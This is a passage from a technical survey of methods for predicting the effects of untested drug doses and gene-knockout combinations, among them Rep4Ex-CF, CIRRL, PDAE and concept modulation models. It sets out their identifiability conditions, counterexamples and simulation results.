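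If c = β, the nutrient example and the direct-effect example produce the same data on A, Z and Y, but the correct predictions at dose 3 differ by 3β. We can tell the two examples apart only by knowing how the laboratory assigned the doses.

The method fails when the direct effect is nonlinear. If the direct effect is A², for example, the regression contains (z − v)², which can't be written as a function of z plus a function of v. More fundamentally, if the direct effect can have any shape, tests at doses up to 1.2 give no information about its size at dose 3.

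### Learning representations for instrumental variables

*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) starts from a similar model. Researchers often compress a high-dimensional X before running an instrumental-variable regression, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. In gene counts, the greatest variation might come from the division cycle, while the drug changes only a few genes. Compression could then discard the drug's effect on those genes. The dose would still affect growth through the discarded part, and the regression would wrongly attribute this effect to the part that remained.

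The remedy is to use the instrument when compressing X. In the linear version, Lin and colleagues regress X on A, find the directions in which A changes X, and project X onto them. They prove that this recovers the hidden features up to an invertible linear map. They then use an instrumental-variable regression to estimate how the features affect Y. In their simulation, changing X in the direction chosen using this method consistently improved the outcome, whereas changing it in the direction chosen after principal component analysis made the outcome worse.

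Unlike the basic Rep4Ex model, their model lets X contain features that A does not affect. But their goal is to learn how to change the treatment X itself to improve the outcome, not to predict the effect of an untested value of A. Their guarantee for the linear version also does not cover a nonlinear f.

Both approaches need a real instrument. *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (2026) describes ZNet, a network designed to construct one by splitting the observed features into a confounding part and an instrumental part. ZNet reduced confounding bias in partly simulated data. The paper warns that if the data contain no true instrument, the constructed one may also be invalid, and that good empirical results should be interpreted with caution. A further difficulty for extrapolation is that a constructed instrument need not correspond to anything an experimenter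 can set.

### Limiting the worst-case error instead

Some methods aim to predict individual outcomes with a limited error under a whole range of shifts, and do not try to identify f. Gnecco and colleagues study this problem with Z measured directly and A available only during training. They allow fewer action variables than features, in which case the data may not determine f. In one of their examples, a single A moves two features:

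- Z₁ = A + V₁
- Z₂ = A + V₂
- Y = Z₁ + U, where U averages V₁ given both residuals

The regression on features and residuals gives Z₁ + V₁. Since Z₁ − Z₂ = V₁ − V₂, this also equals 2Z₁ − Z₂ + V₂, and no amount of data can show which version has the true f. The choice does not affect the average outcome at dose a*, which is a* in both versions.

The boosted control function resolves the ambiguity for individual predictions. It adds to f the part of U that can be predicted from the combinations of features that A cannot change, here Z₁ − Z₂. If V₁ and V₂ are independent with equal variance, the result is 1.5Z₁ − 0.5Z₂ whichever version of f one starts from. Gnecco and colleagues prove that, if shifts in A can be arbitrarily large, no other function of the features has a smaller worst-case squared error. The proof requires conditions on the confounding. It also requires either training data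 that cover the test states or a function class that determines how the curve continues beyond the data.

They also compared the corrected method with an uncorrected one, a comparison missing from the Rep4Ex-CF test. In simulations with ten features and five action variables A, they increased the spread of A to up to ten times its training value. The boosted control function's error stayed roughly constant, while that of an uncorrected random forest grew. Without a shift, the uncorrected forest was better when A moved many of the feature directions. On California house prices, with latitude and longitude as the action variables, the correction reduced the error on some geographical splits, such as training on the north and testing on the south. On the other splits, the two methods performed about equally.

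*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Šola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) presents CIRRL, a method that guards only against shifts up to a chosen size. CIRRL learns hidden features from X and then uses them to fit a linear predictor of Y. A parameter γ sets the largest shift, measured by its mean square relative to the shifts in training, so a shift three times as long as those in training needs γ = 9.

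The running example shows the effect of γ when f is linear and A shifts the features. To minimize the worst-case squared error over doses with mean square s², the predictor's slope should exceed the true slope by r/(1 + s²). At the training value, s² = 0.48, the excess is 0.68r, the same as in the uncorrected regression. Protecting against doses up to 3 requires a γ of about 19 and reduces the excess to 0.1r, so the average prediction at dose 3 is off by 0.3r instead of 2.0r. As γ goes to infinity, the excess goes to zero and the predictor approaches the fully corrected one. For individual outcomes at dose 3, the slightly biased slope gives a smaller squared error than the true slope, because the state still contains a little information about U.

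CIRRL's guarantee assumes that Y is linear in the hidden features, that the encoder recovers them up to an affine map, and that the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions, such as the normal. The guarantee also requires limits on how a shift can change the average of Y. In simulations, CIRRL still outperformed the other methods when the test features came from a skewed distribution, which violates the elliptical assumption.

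Šola, Bühlmann and Shen also tested CIRRL on single-cell data, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 unperturbed cells and data from ten kinds of gene perturbation, and tested on perturbations of other genes. CIRRL generally had smaller errors than both a network trained for average accuracy and one trained to be robust to unlimited shifts, and its performance levelled off once γ exceeded 10. However, CIRRL's predictions used measurements of the nine genes taken after each new perturbation, whereas Rep4Ex-CF has to predict the average outcome at an untested dose without measurements from any cells at that dose.

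## Learning the hidden features from observations

The calculations so far used the cell state Z. In practice, the laboratory has only the transcript counts X and must learn an encoder that maps X back to Z. No encoder can recover Z exactly, because the data do not determine the units or zero point of an unmeasured quantity. Extrapolation does not need exact recovery, but it needs more than many representation learning methods provide.

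### Harmless and harmful distortions

Affine identifiability means that the encoder's output for a cell in state z is h(z) = Hz + c for some invertible matrix H and constant c, which can both remain unknown.

Suppose M = 1 and the encoder returns 5 − 2Z. A cell's output is then −2A + (5 − 2V), which is still a linear function of the dose plus a term independent of the dose. Regressing the output on the dose gives a slope of −2. At dose 3 the method predicts outputs of −1 − 2V, which are the outputs of cells in state 3 + V. The outcome regression learns growth as a function of the output instead of Z, so the change of scale cancels. With several features, H can also mix them, so that one output is, say, the sum of two pathway activities. The predicted growth stays the same, but a single output no longer measures the activity of a single pathway.

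Now suppose the encoder returns Z³. It loses no information, since every number has exactly one cube root. But if V is standard normal, the average output at dose a is

E[(a + V)³] = a³ + 3a,

which is not linear in a. With doses spread evenly between −1.2 and 1.2, the best straight line has a slope of about 3.9 and gives an average output of 11.6 at dose 3, where the true average is 36. The spread changes too. The variance of the output is 15 at dose 0, 60 at dose 1 and 1,068 at dose 3, so no shift of the training residuals can reproduce the outputs at dose 3.

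Nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden sources from nonlinear mixtures, leaves distortions of this kind. Some of these methods use a second variable, such as A, that changes the distribution of the sources. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Modulation Models* that, under the classic guarantees, the features are recovered up to their order and a separate invertible distortion of each one. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that this is not enough for extrapolation. Their model also allows the components of V to be dependent, whereas the best-known version of the theory requires the features to be independent at any given A.

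### The two conditions

The curved average of Z³ provides a reason to reject it. Since Z = MA + V and V is independent of A, the average of the true features is linear in the dose, and so is the average of any affine version of them. Linear invariance requires the same of the encoder φ:

E[φ(X) | A = a] = Wa + b at every a in the training support,

where W and b are the coefficients from a linear regression of φ(X) on A. The residuals of such a regression are always uncorrelated with the dose, whatever the encoder. Linear invariance demands more, namely that they average zero at each dose separately.

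An encoder also passes if it returns the same number for every cell, or if it returns the first of two features twice and drops the second. The invertibility condition rules out both by requiring the encoder to map the possible observations one-to-one onto the whole feature space.

Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that, among differentiable encoders with bounded slope, the ones that meet both conditions are exactly the ones that recover Z up to an affine map. Besides the model itself, with its known number of hidden features, the theorem assumes that:

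- the mixing function g is differentiable with bounded slope;
- V has an analytic density (one that a power series describes around every point), and its characteristic function has no zeros;
- the training support of A contains an open set, which for a single drug means an interval of doses.

The characteristic function of V at frequency t is the factor by which averaging over V shrinks a wave of that frequency. If the factor is zero, averaging removes the wave entirely.

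### How the proof works

The argument is easiest to follow with one drug and one feature.

1. **Differentiate.** Linear invariance gives E[h(Ma + V)] = Wa + b at every tested dose. Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives E[h′(Ma + V)]M = W. The bounded slopes of g and the encoder make it legitimate to differentiate inside the average.
2. **Read the result as a convolution.** Let k(z) = h′(z)M − W, which is zero wherever h has the right constant slope. By step 1, the average of k(t + V) is zero for every t = Ma that the tested doses produce. This average is k blurred by the distribution of V or, in mathematical terms, the convolution of k with the density of −V.
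3. **Extend it.** An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. If the blurred k is analytic, being zero over the tested doses makes it zero at all doses.
4. **Undo the blurring.** By a theorem that Norbert Wiener published in 1932, blurring with a distribution whose characteristic function has no zeros cannot turn a bounded, non-zero function into zero. Therefore k itself is zero, and h is a straight line.
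5. **Use invertibility.** A constant h is also a straight line, but it is not invertible, so the slope of h cannot be zero.

With several features, M must have full row rank, not just be non-zero, so that the actions move Z in every direction. Otherwise, the proof determines the slope of h in only some directions.

Strictly speaking, step 3 needs more than an analytic density. An analytic density can have narrower and narrower peaks far from zero, and blurring with such a density may not give an analytic function. All the simulations used normal distributions for V, which avoid this problem.

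### A distribution that defeats linear invariance

To see why the characteristic function matters, let V be the sum of a uniform variable on [−π, π] and an independent normal variable. It can take any value and has an analytic density, but its characteristic function is zero at frequency 1. Let M = 1 and consider an encoder that gives

h(z) = z + 0.5 sin z.

The slope of h stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so h is invertible. The average output at dose a is a + 0.5E[sin(a + V)]. The uniform part of V covers exactly one period of the sine, so the sine term averages to zero at every dose. The average output is therefore exactly a, and linear invariance holds at every dose, tested or not, even though h is not affine.

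The predictions are still inaccurate. Suppose the normal part has variance 1 and the doses are uniform between −1.2 and 1.2. The method shifts the training residuals, which have a variance of 4.9, but the outputs of real cells at dose 3 would have a variance of 3.8. If growth were the square of the encoder's output, the method would predict an average growth of 13.9 at dose 3, but the true average would be 12.8.

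This encoder could still be ruled out, because the variance of its residual falls from 5.0 at dose 0 to 4.6 at dose 1.2, while in the model the residual has the same distribution at every dose. Linear invariance concerns only averages, so it does not test for this change in variance.

The same problem arises for a uniform part of any width, because averaging over it cancels a sine wave of matching period. It can also arise without a uniform distribution. Saengkyongam and colleagues list mixtures of normal distributions among those that satisfy their assumption, but some mixtures do not. Suppose a dish contains two equally common cell types, and V is normally distributed with the same spread in both, centred on −π/2 in one and π/2 in the other. The characteristic function is again zero at frequency 1, so the same encoder passes. If the split is 60 to 40, the characteristic function has no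 exact zero, but at most a fifth of the wave survives the averaging.

Econometricians call a closely related requirement completeness. *Nonparametric Identification Using Instrumental Variables* (Hu and Shiu, 2017) gives sufficient conditions for it in regression with an instrument. In models with an independent, additive error, completeness holds exactly when the error's characteristic function has no zeros. Any zero also appears in the characteristic function of the observed variable that contains the error, so *A simple test of completeness in a class of nonparametric specification* (Hu and Shiu, 2021) tests for zeros there. In the drug example, the variable that contains V is Z, which nobody observes. Applying the test to the encoder's output would not settle whether completeness holds, because a distorted output may not keep the zero.

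### What a finite sample can distinguish

The theorem assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, an encoder that comes close enough to linear invariance cannot be distinguished from one that satisfies it exactly.

Let V be standard normal, so that the theorem applies, and let h(z) = z + 0.3 sin 3z. Averaging over V shrinks a wave of frequency 3 to about 1% of its height, so the average output stays within about 0.003 of a straight line. The average over 10,000 cells has a standard error of about 0.01, which is too large to reveal the wave.

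Slower distortions are easier to detect, but only over a wide range of doses. The average of Z³ departs from the best-fitting straight line by up to 0.69 for doses from −1.2 to 1.2, but by only up to 0.003 for doses from −0.2 to 0.2. Individual outputs have a standard deviation of about 4 at dose 0, so over the narrow range even the cubed feature would look linear on average. This is probably one reason Rep4Ex-CF did badly at the narrowest range in the earlier simulation.

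Residual variation therefore has two opposite effects. A larger V takes training cells into more states, which extends the range over which the data determine f, but it also blurs the averages more, which makes the right features harder to find.

### The algorithm

Rep4Ex-CF works in two stages. The first trains an encoder and a decoder on A and X, with a loss that rewards both invertibility and linear invariance. The second applies the control-variable correction from the previous section, with the encoder's output in place of Z.

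Only the second stage uses the outcome Y, so cells without growth measurements can still help train the encoder. The encoder also never has to process a cell from the unseen dose, because the prediction reuses the training cells' residuals.

The loss in the first stage is

E|X − X̂|² + μQ,

where X̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of X from the encoder's output and μ is the penalty weight. The first term is the usual autoencoder loss. It promotes invertibility, because the decoder cannot rebuild X if cells in different states have the same output. The second term penalizes departures from linear invariance.

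Q comes from Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler (2020), in *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction*. To compute it, take two cells, multiply their residuals from the regression on A, weight the product by the similarity of their doses, and average over pairs:

Q = E[r · r′ k(A, A′)].

Here r and r′ are the residuals, and the kernel k is close to 1 for similar doses and close to 0 for distant ones. If the residuals average zero at every dose, the products cancel and Q is zero. With the cubed feature and doses up to 1.2, the residuals of cells near the highest dose average 0.69, so the products for pairs of such cells average about 0.48 and raise Q.

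Muandet and colleagues derived this formula by looking for the function of the dose that correlates most strongly with the residuals, among all functions of limited size in a class that the kernel defines. They proved that for suitable kernels, including the Gaussian one that Rep4Ex-CF uses, Q is zero only if the restriction holds. The formula gives the worst violation directly, so training is an ordinary minimization, whereas some other methods search for the worst violation with a second neural network trained against the first.

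The encoder can lower the penalty Q just by shrinking its outputs. If it divides them by 10 and the decoder multiplies them by 10, the reconstruction is unchanged and Q falls by a factor of 100, but the features are no straighter. Something like this seems to happen in practice. In the published scatter plots for one simulation, the penalized encoder's outputs span roughly half a unit, while those of a plain autoencoder span 20 to 30 units. The penalty still improved recovery in the tests, but a small Q alone is not evidence of linear invariance. Rescaling the outputs to a fixed variance before computing Q would keep the encoder from lowering Q by shrinking them.

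### Choosing the penalty weight

If the penalty weight μ is too small, the encoder may not satisfy linear invariance, and if it is too large, reconstruction gets worse. Saengkyongam and colleagues try a list of weights and keep the largest one whose reconstruction loss is less than 20% above the loss without a penalty. This rule doesn't use the true features, but in the example they show, it selects a weight of 100, which also gives the highest R² between the true features and the encoder's output. The 20% cutoff is a rule of thumb, and to save computation they ran the selection only on the first repetition of each experiment.

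They also suggest choosing the smallest weight at which a statistical test based on Q does not reject linear invariance. The test by Muandet and colleagues assumes that the model was fitted on data independent of the test data, so the laboratory would have to set some cells aside. *Kernel Minimum Distance Estimation and Testing with Conditional Moment Restrictions* (Li, Lu and Song, 2026) develops a kernel test that accounts for parameters estimated on the same data. Its theory requires estimation errors to be approximately normal in large samples, which is not generally true for the weights of a neural network. A distorted encoder could easily pass either test if the range of doses were narrow.

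Training can also stop at a poor solution. In their preprint, Saengkyongam and colleagues report initializing the penalized encoder with the weights of a trained plain autoencoder to make optimization easier.

### Test of the encoder alone

The first simulation measured how well the encoder recovers Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues generated data from

Z = sMA + V, X = g(Z),

where s is the strength of A's effect. They drew each component of A uniformly from [−1, 1] and V from a normal distribution, and used a random neural network with ten outputs as g. Z had two or four dimensions, and A had the same number as Z. Each run had 1,000 observations, and they repeated each setting 20 times.

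They then regressed the true Z on the encoder's output and recorded R², which reaches 1 only if the encoder recovers Z perfectly up to an affine map. As s increased to 4, R² rose towards 1 for the penalized autoencoder in both dimensions. It was significantly lower for a plain autoencoder and for a variational autoencoder, which also pushes the distribution of its outputs towards a standard normal.

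The improvement as s increases fits the theory. When A barely moves Z, almost any encoder has averages that look linear over the tested range, so the penalty does little to separate the right encoder from wrong ones. The baselines show that reconstruction alone does not produce the right features. But neither baseline uses A, so the test does not compare the penalty with other ways of using A.

An encoder with a high R² can also still distort the hidden features in ways that matter for extrapolation, because R² mostly reflects common states and extrapolation depends on rare ones. The encoder z + 0.5 sin z from the earlier example would have an R² of about 0.98 with doses between −1.2 and 1.2, but its predictions at dose 3 can be wrong.

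### End-to-end test with several actions

In the second simulation, Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the predictions. They used 2, 4 or 10 action variables and the same number of hidden features, with a ten-dimensional X and 10,000 observations. They generated both f and the confounding with small random networks of tanh units. In training, every component of A lay between −1 and 1. They then tested on 100 new values of A with every component between −3 and −1, and measured the squared error against the true average outcome.

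Over 10 repetitions in each dimension, Rep4Ex-CF had much smaller errors than a neural network that regressed Y on A. Its errors were comparable to those of an oracle version of the method that received the true Z. Learning the features from X therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, although Saengkyongam and colleagues note that the optimization becomes harder when A has several dimensions.

A method can match the oracle and still have large errors. On the published plots, the smallest squared errors seem to be around 0.1 or lower with two features and above 1 with ten. The test values lie far from the training states, particularly in ten dimensions. Given how the simulation draws M and V, a typical test action with ten features moves each feature by about 7.6, while the features' standard deviation in training is about 2.3. With two features, the shift is about 3.4 and the standard deviation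 about 1.3. Few training cells reach such states, so even the oracle has to extrapolate from its fitted function.

Both simulations generated data under the method's assumptions of a linear effect of A, a normal V, enough action variables and no observation noise. The method also requires that different states give different X. This requirement may not have been met, because the random network does not guarantee it, particularly when Z and X both have ten dimensions. Otherwise, the tests show that the algorithm can find the features when the theorem implies they can be found, but they provide little evidence about data in which A affects Z in some other way.

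### When A acts nonlinearly

A nonlinear effect of A is harmless if its form is known, as with the logarithm of the concentration. The true state can also be an unknown nonlinear function of the shifted features MA + V, as long as that function is invertible. One can then take MA + V as Z and treat the function as part of the mixing function.

If the shift is an unknown function of dose that is nonlinear within the range of tested doses, the true features violate linear invariance, and the penalty pushes the encoder away from them. If the shift becomes nonlinear only beyond that range, the training data contain no sign of it. For example, suppose the drug moves the state by exactly its dose up to 1.2, where the receptors are full, and by 1.2 at every higher dose. The encoder can be perfect and the penalty zero, but the method will still extrapolate to a shift of 3 at dose 3. With f(z) = −2z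 + 10 sin z and a standard normal V, it predicts an average outcome of −5.1, while the true average is 3.3.

Yi and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If the map from A to the change in the hidden features is unrestricted, its value at an unseen A can change without affecting any training distribution. They prove that extrapolation works in their class of models if the change in the hidden features is linear in a known transformation of A, and the transformed new value of A is a weighted combination of the transformed training values. The weights sum to 1 but may be negative.

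*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* shows that normally distributed features can be recovered from sufficiently varied shifts, even if the shifts are not linear in A. Linearity is necessary, however, to predict the shift at an intervention that nobody has tried.

### When A has too few dimensions

The theorem needs at least as many action variables as hidden features. Suppose there is one drug and two features, with Z₁ = A + V₁ and Z₂ = V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are independent and standard normal. The second feature might be the stage of the division cycle, which the drug does not affect. Consider an encoder that returns Z₂ correctly but replaces Z₁ with

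Z₁ + 0.5 sin(Z₁) sin(Z₂).

This encoder is invertible, because for any fixed Z₂ the first output rises with Z₁. It also satisfies linear invariance at every dose, because sin(V₂) averages to zero, which removes the extra term. But it distorts the feature that the drug moves, and the distortion changes with the dose, so shifting the residuals gives the wrong distribution at an unseen dose.

The full distribution of X contains more information than the averages. Yi and colleagues study models in which A changes the hidden features in a specified way, for example by shifting the mean of a standard normal distribution. They show that when A varies in too few directions, the part of Z along those directions is still identifiable up to an affine map, but the rest may be arbitrarily distorted. Comparing full distributions at different doses would therefore rule out the encoder above, which linear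 invariance allows.

Saengkyongam and colleagues mention one exception to the requirement. If V varies only in the directions in which A moves the features, the same theory applies within those directions. Real cells are unlikely to meet this condition, because they differ in many ways that a given drug does not affect.

### When A takes only separate values

If the laboratory tests only two doses, every encoder satisfies linear invariance, because a straight line passes through any two averages. More doses help, but no set of equally spaced doses is enough. For example, if M = 1, V is symmetric around zero, and the doses are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the encoder z + 0.1 sin(2πz) is invertible and satisfies linear invariance at every tested dose. This happens because the sine term averages to zero at whole-number doses, though not necessarily between them.

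The proof fails at step 3, which requires an analytic function to be zero on a whole interval. Isolated zeros are not enough, since the sine is analytic and has infinitely many of them without being zero everywhere. Stronger assumptions about V can replace the missing doses. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* proves this for normally distributed features. Without such assumptions, linear invariance helps little with gene knockouts and other interventions that are either present or absent.

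## Predicting new combinations of interventions

Linear invariance requires an interval of doses, which is impossible with gene knockouts. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, instead assumes that V is normally distributed and that the shifts from different interventions add together.

### Shifts that add

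The action variable A is now a list with one entry per gene, 1 if the gene is knocked out and 0 if it is not. With three genes, (0, 0, 0) is the control, (1, 0, 0) is the knockout of gene 1, and (1, 1, 0) is the knockout of genes 1 and 2. The model is still Z = MA + V and X = g(Z). Each column of M is the shift in Z that one knockout causes. If knocking out gene 1 shifts Z by m₁ and knocking out gene 2 shifts it by m₂, knocking out both shifts it by m₁ + m₂.

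The task is to predict the whole distribution of X under a combination of interventions nobody has tried. There is no outcome Y, so there is no outcome regression and no confounding between V and U to correct. Measuring a cell's transcripts destroys it, so the data contain populations of cells under each condition, never the same cell with and without a knockout.

Shifts that add in Z may not add in the measurements. Suppose a transcript count is 100e^Z and each of two knockouts shifts Z by 0.69. The median count is 100 in control cells, about 200 after either knockout and about 400 after both. Adding the two effects on the counts would give only about 300. Some apparent interactions between genes therefore come only from the scale of measurement, and a method that finds Z can remove them.

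Hidden features may also affect one another. If Z₂ = 0.5Z₁ + noise, raising Z₁ by 1 raises Z₂ by 0.5 in every cell, which fits the model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the model also fits any other stable linear network of features, including one with feedback loops. In a nonlinear network, such as Z₂ = Z₁² + noise, raising Z₁ by 1 changes Z₂ by an amount that depends on the cell's initial Z₁. The model can still hold if we treat the noise terms as the hidden features and the network as part of g.

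### When the data determine Z

The identifiability theorem assumes a known number of hidden features and three further conditions:

- The mixing function g is invertible, and both g and its inverse are twice differentiable.
- V is normally distributed. Its mean and covariance can be anything, because g can absorb a change of scale, so we can take V to be standard normal and centre the control cells at zero.
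- The interventions are sufficiently diverse, meaning that the observed shifts, measured from a reference condition such as the control, span the whole space of Z. This takes at least as many conditions besides the reference as there are features.

Any two models that reproduce all the training distributions then have the same hidden features and the same observed shifts, up to a rotation or reflection. This is slightly stronger than affine identifiability, because fixing the covariance of V rules out stretching Z.

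With one feature and one knockout, the proof is short. Suppose the knockout shifts Z by m. At state z, the log of the ratio between the density of knockout cells and the density of control cells is

mz − m²/2.

The measurement x = g(z) has the same log ratio, because g stretches both densities by the same factor. The laboratory can therefore estimate a straight-line function of the hidden state without knowing g. The variance of this log ratio among control cells is m², which gives m up to its sign. If m = 2 and a measurement is 7.4 times as common after the knockout as in the control, its log ratio is 2, so 2z − 2 = 2 and z = 2.

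With several features, each condition gives one linear equation for z, and sufficient diversity ensures there are enough equations to solve.

Normality makes the log ratio a straight line. It also excludes distortions that linear invariance allows. The encoder z + 0.1 sin(2πz), which passed that test at every whole-number dose, fails here because its outputs for control cells are not normal. Under this assumption, d + 1 well-chosen conditions are enough for d features, and an open set of doses is not needed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that other distributions from the exponential family would also work but have not proved it.

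### Which combinations are predictable

Let a₀ be the reference condition. The data determine the distribution of X under an unseen intervention a* if a* − a₀ is a linear combination of the differences a − a₀ for the observed interventions a. The same combination of the observed shifts gives the shift under a*.

For the three genes, the control and the three single knockouts determine every pair and the triple. The rule also works in the other direction. If the laboratory has tested the control and the three pairs, the label for gene 1 alone is

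(1, 0, 0) = ½(1, 1, 0) + ½(1, 0, 1) − ½(0, 1, 1),

so half the sum of the first two pairs' shifts, minus half the third's, gives its shift. For 100 genes, the control and 100 single knockouts determine every larger combination, provided the shifts really add and are diverse enough.

The rule refers to labels because a new intervention's label is all anyone knows about it in advance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate this with two hidden features and three knockouts, whose shifts are m₁ = (1, 0), m₂ = (0, 1) and m₃ = (1, 1). Suppose the training data contain only the control and knockouts 1 and 2. Their shifts span the plane, so the data identify Z. They also determine the result of combining knockouts 1 and 2, which shifts Z by (1, 1). Knockout 3 causes the same shift, so its cells would look the same, but no one could predict them from the training data. A model with m₃ = (5, −2) fits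 those data equally well, because no training cell had gene 3 switched off.

Prior knowledge can supply the missing link. Suppose each gene has an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, taken from the literature, another dataset or a pre-trained model. If the shift is a linear function of the embedding, the span rule applies to embeddings instead of labels. The published example uses these:

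- Gene 1: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- Gene 2: (1, −1, −1, 1)
- Gene 3: (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2)

The third embedding equals the first plus 0.2 times the second, so the model now makes a unique prediction for knockout 3, a shift of m₁ + 0.2m₂ = (1, 0.2). This prediction is wrong for the original example, where m₃ = (1, 1), because the true shifts are not linear in the embeddings. An embedding of (2, 0, 0, 2) for gene 3 would have given the right answer, but we cannot determine from the training data which embedding of gene 3 is better.

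Short embeddings make the span rule easy to meet. If 1,000 genes have embeddings of length 50, then 50 knockouts with linearly independent embeddings would determine the other 950 shifts. This assumes that 50 numbers per gene capture everything relevant to its shift.

### How PDAE works

The perturbation distribution autoencoder, PDAE, estimates this model from data. It has an encoder, a matrix M̂ of estimated shifts and a decoder, and trains them together. For a source condition a and a target condition a′, one comparison takes four steps:

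1. Encode each cell measured under a, which gives an estimate of its Z.
2. Add M̂(a′ − a) to the estimate. This removes the shift of the source condition and applies that of the target.
3. Decode the shifted estimates into simulated measurements. The decoder also receives random noise, so it can produce variation that does not come from Z.
4. Compare the simulated cells with real cells measured under a′.

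For example, suppose g maps Z to the point in the plane at distance e^Z₁ from the origin and angle Z₂. A cell under knockout 1 has Z = (1.2, 0.1), so its measurement is about (3.30, 0.33). To simulate this cell under knockout 2, a perfectly trained PDAE recovers Z, subtracts (1, 0), adds (0, 1) and decodes the result, (0.2, 1.1), as about (0.55, 1.09). There is no real cell to compare with this point, so step 4 compares populations. It uses the energy score, which gives the same loss as in engression, with distances between whole measurement vectors.

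Training minimizes the sum of these losses over all pairs of conditions, including each condition paired with itself, so four conditions give 16 pairs. With unlimited data, the sum reaches its minimum only if every simulated distribution matches the real one.

To predict an unseen combination, PDAE encodes the training cells, shifts the encodings to the new label, decodes them and pools the results. It can use cells from every condition or only the controls. As in Rep4Ex-CF, the training cells supply the residual variation, so the method doesn't need a formula for the distribution of V.

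PDAE has optional losses. One trains the decoder to reproduce the distribution of cells that share an encoding. This loss does not update the encoder, which might otherwise learn the directions of greatest variation instead of those that the interventions change. Another pushes the estimated residuals towards a normal distribution.

The main loss alone does not enforce normality, which leaves a gap between the method and the theorem. Suppose one knockout shifts Z by 1, and the encoder returns h(Z) = Z + 0.1 sin(2πZ). Since h(z + 1) = h(z) + 1, a decoder that inverts h simulates both training distributions perfectly, which minimizes the loss. Predictions are also correct at other whole-number labels, but they are wrong at a label of 0.5, which might stand for partial suppression of the gene, because h(z + 0.5) is not h(z) + 0.5. The normality loss would exclude this solution if given enough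 weight.

### The noise-free simulation

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested PDAE with the distance-and-angle mixing function above. They used the three shifts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), gave each component of V a standard deviation of 0.25, and trained on 16,384 cells from the control and from each single knockout. The test interventions changed one or two labels, which could take fractional values such as (0.4, 0.7, 0).

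All of these tests satisfy the span rule. In 7 of them, the cells' shift lay inside the square whose corners are the four training conditions. In another 14, it lay outside that square, with at least one coordinate between 1 and 2.

The comparison included the compositional perturbation autoencoder (CPA), an earlier network that also adds shifts in a hidden space. Von Kügelgen and colleagues chose its settings from 100 random configurations. They also tried a linear regression of each condition's average measurement on its label. The table gives the error in the predicted mean and the energy distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. Both are averaged over five repetitions.

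| Method | Energy distance, inside | Energy distance, outside | Error in mean, inside | Error in mean, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDAE | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| Linear regression | 0.069 | 0.536 | 0.131 | 0.524 |
| CPA | 0.600 | 1.538 | 0.516 | 1.132 |
| Pooling all training cells | 0.855 | 1.908 | 0.441 | 1.298 |

PDAE was almost exact inside the square, and its errors outside were smaller than linear regression's errors inside. The good results at fractional labels also suggest that training did not produce a wavy encoder like the one above. CPA's energy distances are less informative because it predicts only means, so the test had to build its distributions by moving the reference cells. But its errors in the mean were also large. The simulation satisfied every assumption of the theory, and its measurements had only two dimensions and no noise. PDAE's advantage over linear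 regression shrank when noise increased and disappeared on real gene data.

### When the decoder fails

The larger errors outside the square came from the decoder. The combination (1, 0, 1), for example, shifts Z by (2, 1). PDAE had learned the hidden features up to an affine map and placed the new cells correctly in that space, but the decoder turned them into measurements that did not fully match the true ones.

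Half of the cells under this combination have Z₁ above 2, but the expected number of such cells among the 65,536 training cells is about one. The decoder therefore had almost no data for converting these states into measurements. A decoder that had learned the distance e^Z₁ perfectly up to Z₁ = 1.5 and continued in a straight line would give 6.7 at Z₁ = 2 and 9.0 at Z₁ = 2.5, where the true distances are 7.4 and 12.2. By contrast, the combination (1, 1, 0) shifts Z by (1, 1), just as knockout 3 does, so the decoder was trained on thousands of cells in the relevant region and the prediction was accurate.

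The limit on coverage that applied to the outcome function f also applies to g. The theorem avoids this limit only by assuming unlimited data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think that the networks in their simulation happened to extrapolate fairly well and that worse examples are possible.

### A criterion based on density ratios

The concept modulation models of Yi and colleagues do not require an intervention to shift Z. Each value of A selects a distribution for Z, and the mixing function turns Z into X. The central quantity is the log-density ratio

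Δₐ(z) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀),

which they call the attribute potential. For a standard normal Z that moves by m, it is the straight line mz − m²/2 from the proof above.

Suppose two models reproduce all the training distributions. An invertible map τ then converts the hidden features of one into those of the other, and their log-density ratios satisfy

Δ′ₐ(z) = Δₐ(τ(z))

at every training condition. Yi and colleagues prove that the two models also agree about X at an unseen a if and only if the same equation holds there. Nobody can check the equation directly at an untried intervention. Its use is to show what an assumption must achieve, which is to tie the new log-density ratio to the observed ones.

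The previous section's condition, linearity in a known transformation φ(a) of the label, makes such predictions possible. Only Δₐ(z) has to be linear in φ(a), apart from a constant, and the coefficients may depend on z in any way. If φ(a*) lies in the affine hull of the training values of φ (the weighted sums whose weights add to 1), the same weights combine the observed equations into the new one. This leaves only an unknown constant, which must be zero because both densities integrate to 1. When φ(a) = a and the reference is among the training conditions, the affine-hull condition is the same as the span rule.

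For two knockouts, linearity means that

p(z | both) is proportional to p(z | 1) · p(z | 2) / p(z | control).

When the interventions shift a normal distribution by m₁ and m₂, this formula gives a normal distribution shifted by m₁ + m₂. It can also describe interventions that change the spread of Z. Suppose Z is normal with mean zero, and its precision (one over the variance) is 1 in the control, 2 under knockout 1 and 3 under knockout 2. The formula then gives the pair a precision of 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The assumption cannot hold for every pair. If the knockouts have precisions of 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives −0.1, which is impossible because a precision must be positive.

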